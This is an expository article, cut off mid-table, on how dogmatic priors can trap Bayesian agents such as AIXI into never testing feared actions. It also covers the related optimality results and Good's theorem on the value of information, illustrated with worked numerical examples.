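# Dogmatic Priors and Self-Confirming Beliefs: When a Bayesian Agent Never Tests What It Fears

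## How an agent's actions decide what it can learn

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about the world, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result. Much of the model's appeal comes from a theorem that the agent's predictions quickly approach the truth if the true hypothesis starts with any probability above zero. In its original form, though, the theorem applies to an observer that takes no actions.

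An agent's actions decide which evidence it gets. A diner who thinks the restaurant across the road will poison its customers eats elsewhere, and good dinners elsewhere provide no evidence about that restaurant. The belief may be false even if the diner reasons without error. It is self-confirming only in the sense that acting on it never produces evidence against it. The extreme case is the dogmatic prior, a starting set of probabilities that gives heavy weight to a world where the agent never receives any reward again after departing from a chosen course of action.

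### Agents, environments and rewards

The most general setting for the problem comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a cycle in which the agent repeatedly takes one of finitely many actions, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything the agent has done and received so far. A policy is a rule that says which action to take after each history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and next action. In one of Leike's examples, a robot acts by moving motors and sending data over a network, observes through cameras and other sensors, and might receive its reward from a human supervisor.

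In an environment of this kind, the agent's action at step 3 may change every reward from step 4 onwards. There can therefore be traps, which are low-reward situations that no later action can escape. Much of the standard theory assumes there are no traps, but they matter a great deal here.

The sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so the agent discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 0.5 at every step then has a total of 0.5. The value of the policy is the expectation of this total.

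Rewards beyond the next H steps have a combined weight of γ^H, which shrinks exponentially as H grows. The effective horizon is the smallest H for which this weight is no more than a chosen share of the total. If that share is 1%, the horizon is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and 44 steps for γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore places almost no value on a discovery whose rewards are a thousand steps away.

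### Hypotheses, the mixture and AIXI

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a countable list of candidates, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. Each hypothesis on the list is a complete environment with a prior weight above zero, and the weights add up to 1. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives hypothesis ν the posterior weight

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

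Here ν(h) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, taking the agent's actions as given. The denominator ξ(h) is the average of these probabilities over all hypotheses in the list, weighted by their priors. This average is the Bayesian mixture, which the agent uses to predict and plan.

The probability that the policy picks a given action after a given history is the same whichever environment is the true one, so it cancels in this formula, and the agent's own choices don't count as evidence. They affect learning only by determining which of a hypothesis's predictions are tested.

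AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a version of this agent whose hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI takes the actions that maximise expected discounted reward under this weighted mixture. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers use it as an ideal to measure practical agents against.

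When such an agent plans, it takes into account what it would know at each later point. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) note in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that it will therefore choose an action just to gather information if the lower uncertainty would raise its expected reward. If it leaves something untested, it has already considered the benefits of the test and found them too small.

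### What an observer can count on

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an exact bound on the errors of an agent that takes no actions and only predicts the next symbol in a sequence. If the sequence is deterministic and the true hypothesis has prior weight w, then the probability that the agent's mixture assigns to wrong symbols, summed over all steps, is at most ln(1/w).

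The mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w times the probability under the true hypothesis. That hypothesis gives the true sequence probability 1, so the mixture gives it a probability of at least w, however long it runs. This probability is also the product of the probabilities p that the mixture gave to the right symbol at each step, so the sum of −ln p over all steps is at most ln(1/w). Since 1 − p, the probability on wrong symbols, is never larger than −ln p, its sum over all steps is also at most ln(1/w).

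Suppose a machine prints 1 forever, and an observer gives a weight of 0.01 to "always 1" and 0.99 to "a fair coin". At first the observer puts a probability of 0.495 on the next symbol being 0. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of "always 1", which leads by 128 to 99 after seven symbols. The probabilities the observer puts on a 0, added up over the infinite run, come to about 3.6, which is below the limit for w = 0.01 of ln 100, or about 4.6.

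Leike counts wrong guesses instead. When the symbol to which the mixture gives the highest probability turns out wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the sequence so far at least halves. Because that probability can never fall below w, the number of wrong guesses is limited. With a weight of 0.01, the mixture can make at most six in total. With a weight of one in a million, it can make at most 19, and the limit on misplaced probability rises from 4.6 to 13.8. Both limits only about triple when the truth starts out ten thousand times less credible.

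When the world is random, even a perfect predictor sometimes guesses wrong, so we measure error as the distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. The *Treatise* uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum over symbols of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The expected total over all time is again at most ln(1/w). The same limit holds for ordinary squared differences, which the oldest result of this kind used. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits that result to Ray Solomonoff, the founder of the theory of universal prediction, who bounded the total squared error in terms of the length of the shortest program for the true distribution.

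The guarantee holds only if the truth is on the list, since a hypothesis with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever happens, and only if the predictor is the exact mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose total expected log loss (the usual penalty for giving low probability to what then happens) exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. In the worst case, such a predictor suffers an extra error of order η/w, where w is the truth's weight. The factor 1/w is a hundred for a truth with weight 0.01 and a million for a truth with weight one in a million. Real learners are all approximate, so the logarithmic bound can understate their error.

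### What changes when the observer acts

The guarantee also holds for agents, but it covers only predictions about the actions they take. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of actions, the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the truth. If an agent takes action A a thousand times, that total includes a thousand predictions about A and none about action B. Had it taken B instead, the same limit would have applied to its predictions about B. An agent with a prior weight of 0.01 on the truth could therefore learn about B by taking it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it ever will.

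What happens under the actions an agent takes is usually called on-policy, and what happens under the actions it does not take is called off-policy. Leike proves on-policy convergence, meaning that with probability 1 the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following approaches that policy's true value. This is a strong result because it covers the policy's whole discounted future as well as the next step. It does not show that the policy is good. Another policy may have a higher true value but a lower estimated one, in which case the agent has no reason to follow it and never discovers the error.

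Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not of "counterfactual actions that it does not take". Leike's *Exploration Potential* (2016) adds that an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows even if its model of the world never approaches the truth.

Researchers conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this conjecture failed, because AIXI may never act optimally if its prior is badly chosen. A better prior would not make the conjecture true. Kim and Lee cite a theorem of Tor Lattimore and Hutter showing that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's under any prior, can guarantee in all environments that its value will end up within less than a quarter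 of the best attainable.

### Two hypotheses and two actions

The smallest example needs two actions and two hypotheses that differ only about B.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| "B is safe" | pays 0.5 each time | pays 1 each time |
| "B is ruinous" | pays 0.5 each time, if the agent has never taken B | pays 0, and so does every action afterwards |

Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.4 on "safe" and 0.6 on "ruinous", or odds of 2 to 3. It takes A and receives 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of this reward's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Both probabilities are 1, so the odds remain 2 to 3, even after a million rounds of A. Taking B once would reveal which hypothesis is true.

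In general, the odds between two hypotheses do not change while both predict the same results for the actions the agent takes. This holds even if A's rewards are random, as long as both hypotheses give the same probabilities for them. Other hypotheses do not affect these odds either. If a third predicted that A gives a reward of 0.3, the first reward would refute it, and its weight would pass to the other two in proportion to their weights, leaving their ratio unchanged. But the predictions must be exactly equal. If the two hypotheses gave even slightly different probabilities for A's rewards, and continued to do so, enough rounds of A would separate them.

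Suppose B is in fact safe. The agent's predictions about A have been perfect from the first round, so its total error is zero and every guarantee above holds, but the agent will always earn half of what it could.

Whether the agent stays with A depends on the expected payoffs as well as the odds rule. With a weight of 0.6 on ruin, B is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and A is worth 0.5, so A is the better choice. Choosing A never changes these numbers, so A remains the better choice in every round. If the weight on ruin were below one half, the agent would choose B immediately and learn the truth.

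Suppose the second hypothesis is milder, so that taking B gives a reward of 0 in that round but doesn't change A's later rewards. The agent then loses only one round's reward if the trial goes badly. Let p be the weight on the bad hypothesis and let γ be 0.99. Trying B once and then taking whichever action has turned out best has a value of (1 − p) + p × 0.99 × 0.5, which is more than 0.5 when p is below about 0.99. For a less patient agent with γ = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.91.

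In both versions, choosing A yields no evidence about B, but a weight of 0.6 on the bad hypothesis permanently deters the agent from trying B in one version and barely deters it in the other. Whether a rational agent keeps choosing A depends not only on that weight but also on its patience and its chance of recovering from a bad trial.

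## A prior that makes a universal agent obey any policy

The agent in the last example stayed with A because one of its two hypotheses, with a weight of 0.6, made B ruinous. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI can also be trapped, even though its list contains every computable environment, including countless ones in which B does no harm. For any policy π that a computer program can carry out, they constructed a prior under which AIXI follows π as long as the reward it expects from π stays above a threshold, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. This prior includes every environment on the list. They called it the dogmatic prior because the fear of hell, their word for a reward of 0 forever, makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology".

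### Building the prior

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted average of all the environments on AIXI's list. For this theorem, the list also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Including them puts ξ itself on the list, so we can treat the whole mixture as a single hypothesis.

A second environment, D, produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent follows π. D gives a reward of 0 at the agent's first departure from π and at every step after that, whatever the agent does. A program for D has to run π alongside the agent and compare their actions at each step, so π must be computable.

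The dogmatic prior gives D a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ D + (ε/2) ξ.

An environment with weight w in ξ has a weight of at least (ε/2)w in ξ′, so no positive weight drops to zero and ξ′ is still a universal mixture. The weights 1/2 and ε/2 add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Dividing each by their sum gives 1/(1 + ε) for D and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.1, these are about 0.909 and 0.091.

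### Why the agent never departs

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and its history is h. D and ξ gave h the same probability, so the posterior weight of D is

w(D | h) = ½ D(h) / (½ D(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

The history cancels, so D has the same weight after a million steps as it had at the start. In the two-action example, even a slight difference between the two hypotheses' predictions about A would eventually have separated them. Here no such difference can appear, because D copies ξ while the agent follows π. As ξ's predictions improve with experience, D's improve in exactly the same way.

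Let V be the value of following π from here on, as ξ estimates it. D agrees with ξ about everything that happens under π, so V is also the value of π under D, and therefore under ξ′. Departing from π is worth 0 under D. Under ξ it is worth at most 1, because all values lie between 0 and 1. The agent therefore values a departure at no more than

0 × 1/(1 + ε) + 1 × ε/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Whenever V is greater than ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one.

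The agent follows π until V falls to ε or below. Even if it plans to take π's action now and deviate later, it faces the same weights and the same comparison at the next step, so it puts off deviating again.

### Guessing wrong on purpose

Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 otherwise. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns 1/3 on average, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the sums for a patient agent are as follows.

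| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Value of following π | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.909 | 0.333 | 0 |
| ξ | 0.091 | 0.333 | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.333 | at most 0.091 |

AIXI follows π and does worse than chance, even when it can predict the sequence. Suppose every bit is 1 and π guesses 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. When a guess of 0 is wrong, the agent learns that the bit was 1, so it can soon predict the next bit with near certainty. It still guesses 0 two times out of three, because it expects that guessing 1 at those steps would end all future reward.

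A weight of 0.909 is more than this example requires. If following π has value v, and departing from it has value u when that does not lead to hell, then a weight p on hell deters the agent whenever (1 − p)u < v, or equivalently p > 1 − v/u. Here v is 1/3 and u is at most 1, so any weight above 2/3 is enough. In the two-action example, v was 0.5 and u was 1, so the threshold was 1/2. The required weight rises as the value of the present policy falls relative to the alternative. To keep the agent on any policy worth more than ε, however good the alternatives, a prior must therefore put nearly all its weight on hell when ε is small.

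The same reasoning applies to other standard tasks. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep playing any machine whose average payout is above zero.

### When the agent breaks out

The agent may leave π once V is no greater than ε, since it then has little to lose. How low V must fall depends on the value of the alternatives. If ξ values the best departure at 0.6, the agent with ε = 0.1 values it at 0.6 × 0.091, or about 0.055, so it follows π until V falls below that.

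After a single departure from the policy, the agent's choices depend only on ξ. If a positive reward follows, it refutes D, which gave that reward a probability of zero. If no reward follows, D gains weight, but it now predicts 0 for every action and so gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

Someone who wanted AIXI to stop following π could therefore try giving it no reward while it does so. A commenter in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the theorem on the forum LessWrong, doubted that this would work when ε is very small, since AIXI might still receive occasional rewards by accident. A very patient agent that receives a stray reward of 1 once in 100,000 steps earns 0.00001 per step on average. If ε is one in a million, that average is ten times ε.

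In the bit-prediction task, the dogmatic prior does not trap an agent with a horizon of one step, because the agent cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent as so hedonistic that "no threat of hell can deter it". When π is about to guess wrong, following it is worth almost nothing under either hypothesis, while the other guess is worth 0.091. The agent therefore makes the other guess, receives a reward of 1 and refutes D.

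An agent with a somewhat longer horizon can also deviate from π. Just before two wrong guesses, following π has a discounted value of γ²/(1 + γ + γ²). For γ = 0.9 this is about 0.30, well above 0.091. It falls below 0.091 only when γ is less than about 0.37, and an agent that impatient would deviate once it had learned the sequence. Patience makes the agent more obedient here because the feared loss is permanent, whereas in the milder version of the two-action example it made the agent more willing to try B.

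### What becomes of AIXI's optimality

AIXI had been a standard of ideal behaviour because Hutter and others had proved it optimal in several senses. Leike and Hutter used the dogmatic prior to re-examine those senses of optimality.

One of them is the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, named after Hutter and Shane Legg. A policy's score is its value averaged over all computable environments, each weighted by the prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the same prior defines both the agent and the score. Leike and Hutter showed that if the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

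The first step of the proof is that AIXI can imitate any computable policy π. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight given to future rewards. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and π has a value above zero under ξ after each of them, because ξ includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever. So one can choose ε below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies π for 459 steps, and its value differs from that of π by at most 0.01 in any environment. If π is a list of the first 459 actions of an agent that tries to minimise its reward, it is computable and has nearly the lowest score, so the AIXI that copies it does too.

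One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to score it. If that prior puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Under another prior, a policy of doing nothing scores within ε of the highest score.

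Another sense was Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that no agent that acts can have error bounds like those for a pure predictor, so he had to introduce weaker measures of performance, including Pareto optimality.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, so the criterion rules out no policy. Suppose a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take and 0 forever if it does not. In that environment π earns more reward than the rival, which contradicts the assumption.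 The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one of π's actions.

Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. It scrambles the agent's actions inside the hypotheses so that, averaged over all hypotheses, the first m observations and rewards don't depend on what the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. A dogmatic prior, by contrast, makes one chosen policy the only optimal one. An indifference prior has to be built for a particular m, and the proof fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the prior stays the same.

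### Orseau's earlier proof

An earlier result covers every prior that gives all computable environments some weight, not only the strange prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning optimal on average in the long run. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the result to any fixed prior. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, the key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau published a later version of his result in 2013 as *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*.

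One proof uses an environment with two actions. Action B gives a reward of 1/2. Action A starts a detour without rewards, and a detour that starts at step t lasts until at most 1/t of the value of the future remains. If AIXI took A infinitely often, the true value of its policy at those steps would be at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of that value would have to shrink towards zero too.

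But if this environment is the true one, AIXI's estimate of what it can earn never falls below w/2, where w is the environment's prior weight. The environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below w, and in it the agent could earn 1/2 at every step by always taking B. So there is a step t₀ after which AIXI never takes A.

A second environment is identical up to t₀, but from then on A gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same experiences in both environments, so it keeps taking B and gets a reward of 1/2 per step forever when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, because the agent settles for a strategy once further exploration no longer seems worth the lost reward.

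In this argument, the agent may have explored for a long time, and its mistake is to stop. A better prior can delay the stopping point, but for each prior there is an environment that changes just after that point. The dogmatic prior adds a hypothesis that exploring leads to hell, which can prevent even the first exploratory action.

It is fair to hold this against AIXI because other idealised agents do better. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that, under any reasonable discounting, no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, which would require it to play optimally in the limit with no lapses. Weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to keep exploring forever, less and less often. Under geometric discounting some agents can achieve this, but no computable agent can. AIXI does not meet this weaker standard, whereas BayesExp does by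 adding deliberate exploration. Thompson sampling meets a related standard by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses.

### When no mistake is permanent

Leike and Hutter name one important exception. The Bayesian agent's value approaches the best attainable if every hypothesis it considers is an ergodic Markov decision process and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get back from any state its mistakes lead to.

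This is because exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a limited number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps become a negligible part of what the agent cares about, so even a high prior probability that they will go badly eventually stops deterring it.

The growing horizon is essential. Under the geometric discounting used so far, the horizon is constant. Suppose a hypothesis predicts that departing from π will bring 10,000 steps without reward, followed by a full recovery. For an agent with γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 459 steps, that is as bad as hell, so a prior can trap the agent with this hypothesis.

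The exception also restricts the agent's hypotheses. Even if no mistake is permanent in the real environment, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior still considers environments where some are, and it can remain stuck in any loop that gives some reward. To benefit from the exception, the designer must know beforehand that no mistake is permanent and exclude every hypothesis in which one is.

### Is the prior unnatural?

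Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial, objective optimality result for AIXI remains, and that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of prior. This was a considerable concession, since Hutter invented AIXI. Several commenters on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* make the common reply that the prior is rigged, and one writes that the probability of hell was raised "artificially". They suspect that an ordinary programming language would not cause the problem, though they admit they have no proof.

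The programming language matters because an environment's weight depends on the length of its program, which depends on the machine that runs it. The machine here is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a prior means choosing such a machine, and a dogmatic prior corresponds to one on which D has a very short program.

A rough count supports the suspicion. On an ordinary machine, a program for D has to contain everything needed for ξ, plus π and a routine for comparing actions. If this takes ten extra bits, D's prior weight is about 1/1,000 of ξ's. By the formula above, a weight that small deters the agent only from alternatives less than about 0.1% better than π. Another environment promises the opposite of D's threat by giving a reward of 1 forever after the agent departs from π, and its program should be about as long as D's. An ordinary machine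 would therefore give the promise and the threat similar weights, while the dogmatic prior raises only the threat's. This is far from a proof, because AIXI's list contains infinitely many other threats and promises, and nobody has added them up.

One could try to exclude rigged machines by requiring that they be close to an ordinary one. The usual measure of closeness is the length of a compiler, the extra code that lets one machine run programs written for the other. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on this length for the machines they constructed. In these bounds, U is the ordinary machine, and K is the length of the shortest program on U.

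| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |

For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs 4 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. For ε = 0.001 it needs 10, and for ε of one in a million it needs 20. The length of the compiler that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs depends mainly on how complicated the policy π is, and "always do nothing" is very simple. A limit on compiler length would therefore exclude some dogmatic priors but not those that enforce simple policies. It also wouldn't determine which machine counts as the ordinary one.

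Such small differences hardly matter for a pure predictor. With ε = 0.1, the true environment keeps at least a twentieth of its weight when ξ′ replaces ξ. In a deterministic sequence, this raises the upper bound on the total probability the predictor puts on wrong symbols over all time by ln 20, or about 3. The same change can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it could have earned.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find a natural choice of machine. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so he studied a process in which universal computers randomly emulate one another. If the process had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that further emulation leaves unchanged, each computer's probability would measure how natural it is. Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all computers. He also argued that the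 reason suggests every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too, although restricting the set of computers might reduce that dependence.

Two recent papers question whether simplicity can settle the choice of prior. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that for any finite list of hypotheses, every prior with positive weights is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. In the example with ε = 0.1, D has weight 0.909 and ξ has weight 0.091. If D has a 1-bit codeword, ξ has a 4-bit codeword, and each bit halves the weight, the simplicity prior gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/16, each within a factor of two of the original. Relative to this code, the dogmatic prior favours the simpler hypothesis. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring intelligence by performance across many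 environments, but rejects Occam's razor as their reason for giving simple environments more weight.

The objection that the dogmatic prior is unnatural is therefore plausible, but nobody has devised a test for whether a prior is natural.

### Optimal on average

Another way to defend AIXI is to accept that it depends on its prior but deny that this is a defect. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. Legg, Hutter and Orseau, who are among the people closest to the dispute, co-wrote the paper.

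The claim is true, and Leike and Hutter's theorem does not contradict it. If hell really is 90% likely, an agent that stays with π is acting sensibly. One LessWrong commenter adds that the right amount of exploration must depend on the prior, since a different bad prior would make AIXI explore too much.

But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior is also optimal on average under its own prior, even when it guesses two out of three bits wrong, so this standard cannot distinguish it from an AIXI that behaves well. Whether the average means anything depends on whether the prior is reasonable, and the search for a natural machine did not settle that question.

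*Quantum AIXI* (2025) still repeats the older claims that AIXI is Pareto optimal and self-optimising. Every policy is Pareto optimal. A self-optimising agent's value approaches the best attainable in every environment in a class, provided some policy can achieve this throughout the class. Leike and Hutter point out that the self-optimising theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments.

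Some LessWrong commenters proposed an initial learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try actions it would otherwise avoid. This would work immediately in the dogmatic case, since one forced departure removes the influence of D. Another commenter replied with a prior that gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator would run that test, so the learning phase would not rule out the hypothesis.

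Genewein and colleagues write that theorists often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This could help an agent that fears something other people or machines have already tried, because the data would include the results. It would help much less with an action that nobody has taken, since a hypothesis about that action can agree with all the data collected so far.

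## Deciding whether to run a test that may be fatal

An agent that fears an untried action would like to learn its result without taking it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian agent never does worse in expectation by making a free observation before it chooses than by choosing at once. But often the only way to learn about an action is to take it, and then Good's theorem doesn't apply.

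### Why a free observation never hurts

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's proof to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. He was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus everything else known about the race. Ayer asked why, if both are correct, anyone should prefer to bet using the second. Good answered that bets based on more evidence have a higher expected payoff. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in an unpublished note.

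Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give a simple example. One urn holds only black marbles and another only white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from, and the agent may take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without further information, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent takes it. If the agent can first find out which urn the coin picked, it bets only if the urn is the black one, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

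The general proof is short. Let f(j, k) be the probability that the observation has result k, multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that result. An agent that chooses at once has to take the same action whatever k would have been, so the best it can expect is the largest value of Σₖ f(j, k) for any single j. Call that action j₀. An agent that looks first can take the best action for each result, and expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). For every k, the best action is at least as good as j₀, so maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ f(j₀, k). Adding these inequalities over all k gives

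Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal only if some single action is best after every possible result. An observation therefore has positive value if it could change the agent's choice, and no value otherwise. This value is an average over the possible results. In the urn example, the agent expects 1 before it looks, but it may then learn that the marble will be white and end up with 0.

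In the two-action example with v = 0.5 for action A and a weight of w = 0.6 on the hypothesis that B is ruinous, suppose a safe B is worth u = 0.9 instead of 1. A free and perfectly reliable report would let the agent take B if it is safe and A otherwise, for an expected value of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. This is 0.16 more than the agent would get by taking A without the report.

Less reliable reports are worth less. Suppose an alarm rings with probability 0.9 if B is ruinous and 0.2 if B is safe. If the alarm stays silent, the agent's probability that B is ruinous falls from 0.6 to 0.16, so the agent takes B. If it rings, that probability rises to 0.87, so the agent stays with A. The expected result is 0.598, which is 0.098 higher than without the alarm.

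The statistician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is better than another for every decision anyone might face. His *Comparison of Experiments* shows that replacing an experiment's result with the probabilities it implies when all possibilities start out equally likely doesn't change what a decision-maker can achieve. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sets out several equivalent criteria for when one experiment is better. One is that adding random noise to the better experiment can produce the other. The better experiment also spreads the posterior weights further apart.

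Suppose the result of a coin toss replaces the alarm's reading half the time. The weight on ruin then moves to 0.41 after silence and 0.75 after an alarm, instead of 0.16 and 0.87, and the alarm adds only 0.014 to the agent's expected value. With slightly more noise, the agent would not take B even after silence, so the alarm would be worthless.

### What the proof assumes

Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good assumed the experiment is free, does not affect the state of the world in any relevant way, and leaves the same actions available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so it can't be used again.

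The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. Another character updates correctly but always picks the worst option. Either could reasonably decline free evidence.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a more technical list of conditions. One is act-state independence, which means that the agent's choice does not affect which state of the world is true. Another is dynamic consistency, which roughly means that the agent will later carry out the plan it now prefers. The prior probabilities must also add up to 1, even over an infinite list. The guarantee can fail in games, where other players may react to what the agent knows.

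On the other hand, the agent doesn't have to learn anything for certain. Skyrms describes Paul Graves's extension of the theorem to observations that only make a statement more or less probable. The agent has to trust the change in its probabilities in advance, meaning that if it learned that its later probability for a statement would be 0.7, it would adopt 0.7 now.

### When the only test is the feared action

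Suppose the agent has no report and no alarm, and can learn about B only by taking it. Taking B gives the same information as the perfect report, but if B turns out to be ruinous, the agent can't go back to A, so it gets 0 instead of 0.5. The test is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.66 for the report. The agent should refuse the test because A is worth 0.5.

In general, the information is worth (1 − w)(u − v), the chance that B is safe times the improvement it would bring. Taking B to get it carries an expected loss of wv, the chance of ruin times the value of the present course. The loss exceeds the gain when (1 − w)u < v, or equivalently w > 1 − v/u, which is the same threshold as for a dogmatic prior. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.9, the threshold is 0.44. If u is only 0.51, it falls to about 0.02. An agent facing a 5% chance of ruin should therefore take B if it could nearly double its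 reward, but not if it could gain only 2%.

Some outcomes are worse than getting nothing. If B brings a loss of L when the fear is true, its expected value is (1 − w)u − wL, and the agent refuses B when w > (u − v)/(u + L).

| Loss L if the fear is true | Threshold for u = 0.9 | Threshold for u = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
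| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |

Suppose a diner expects a slightly better meal across the road and values their life at a thousand times the scale of these rewards. They should stay away if the chance of fatal poisoning is more than about one in 100,000.

The threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows. If losses are unbounded, a hypothesis with any weight above zero can prevent its own test, provided the loss it predicts is large enough. With u = 0.9, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million prevents the test if it predicts a loss of at least about 400,000.

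Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 limits this effect but does not remove it. If we rescale the case with u = 0.9 and L = 10 so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, A is worth about 0.955 and B about 0.991, but the threshold is still 0.04. So even on a bounded scale, a small fear can decide the choice for an agent that is already doing well and could do only slightly better.

### What makes a test worth running

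In the milder version of the two-action example, the agent lost only one round to a bad trial. Suppose instead that a bad trial leads to m rounds without reward, after which the agent can return to A. With a discount factor of γ per round, the agent should refuse the trial only if w > (u − v)/(u − γᵐv). The thresholds for γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| Rounds lost if the trial goes badly | Threshold for u = 0.9 | Threshold for u = 0.51 |
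|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
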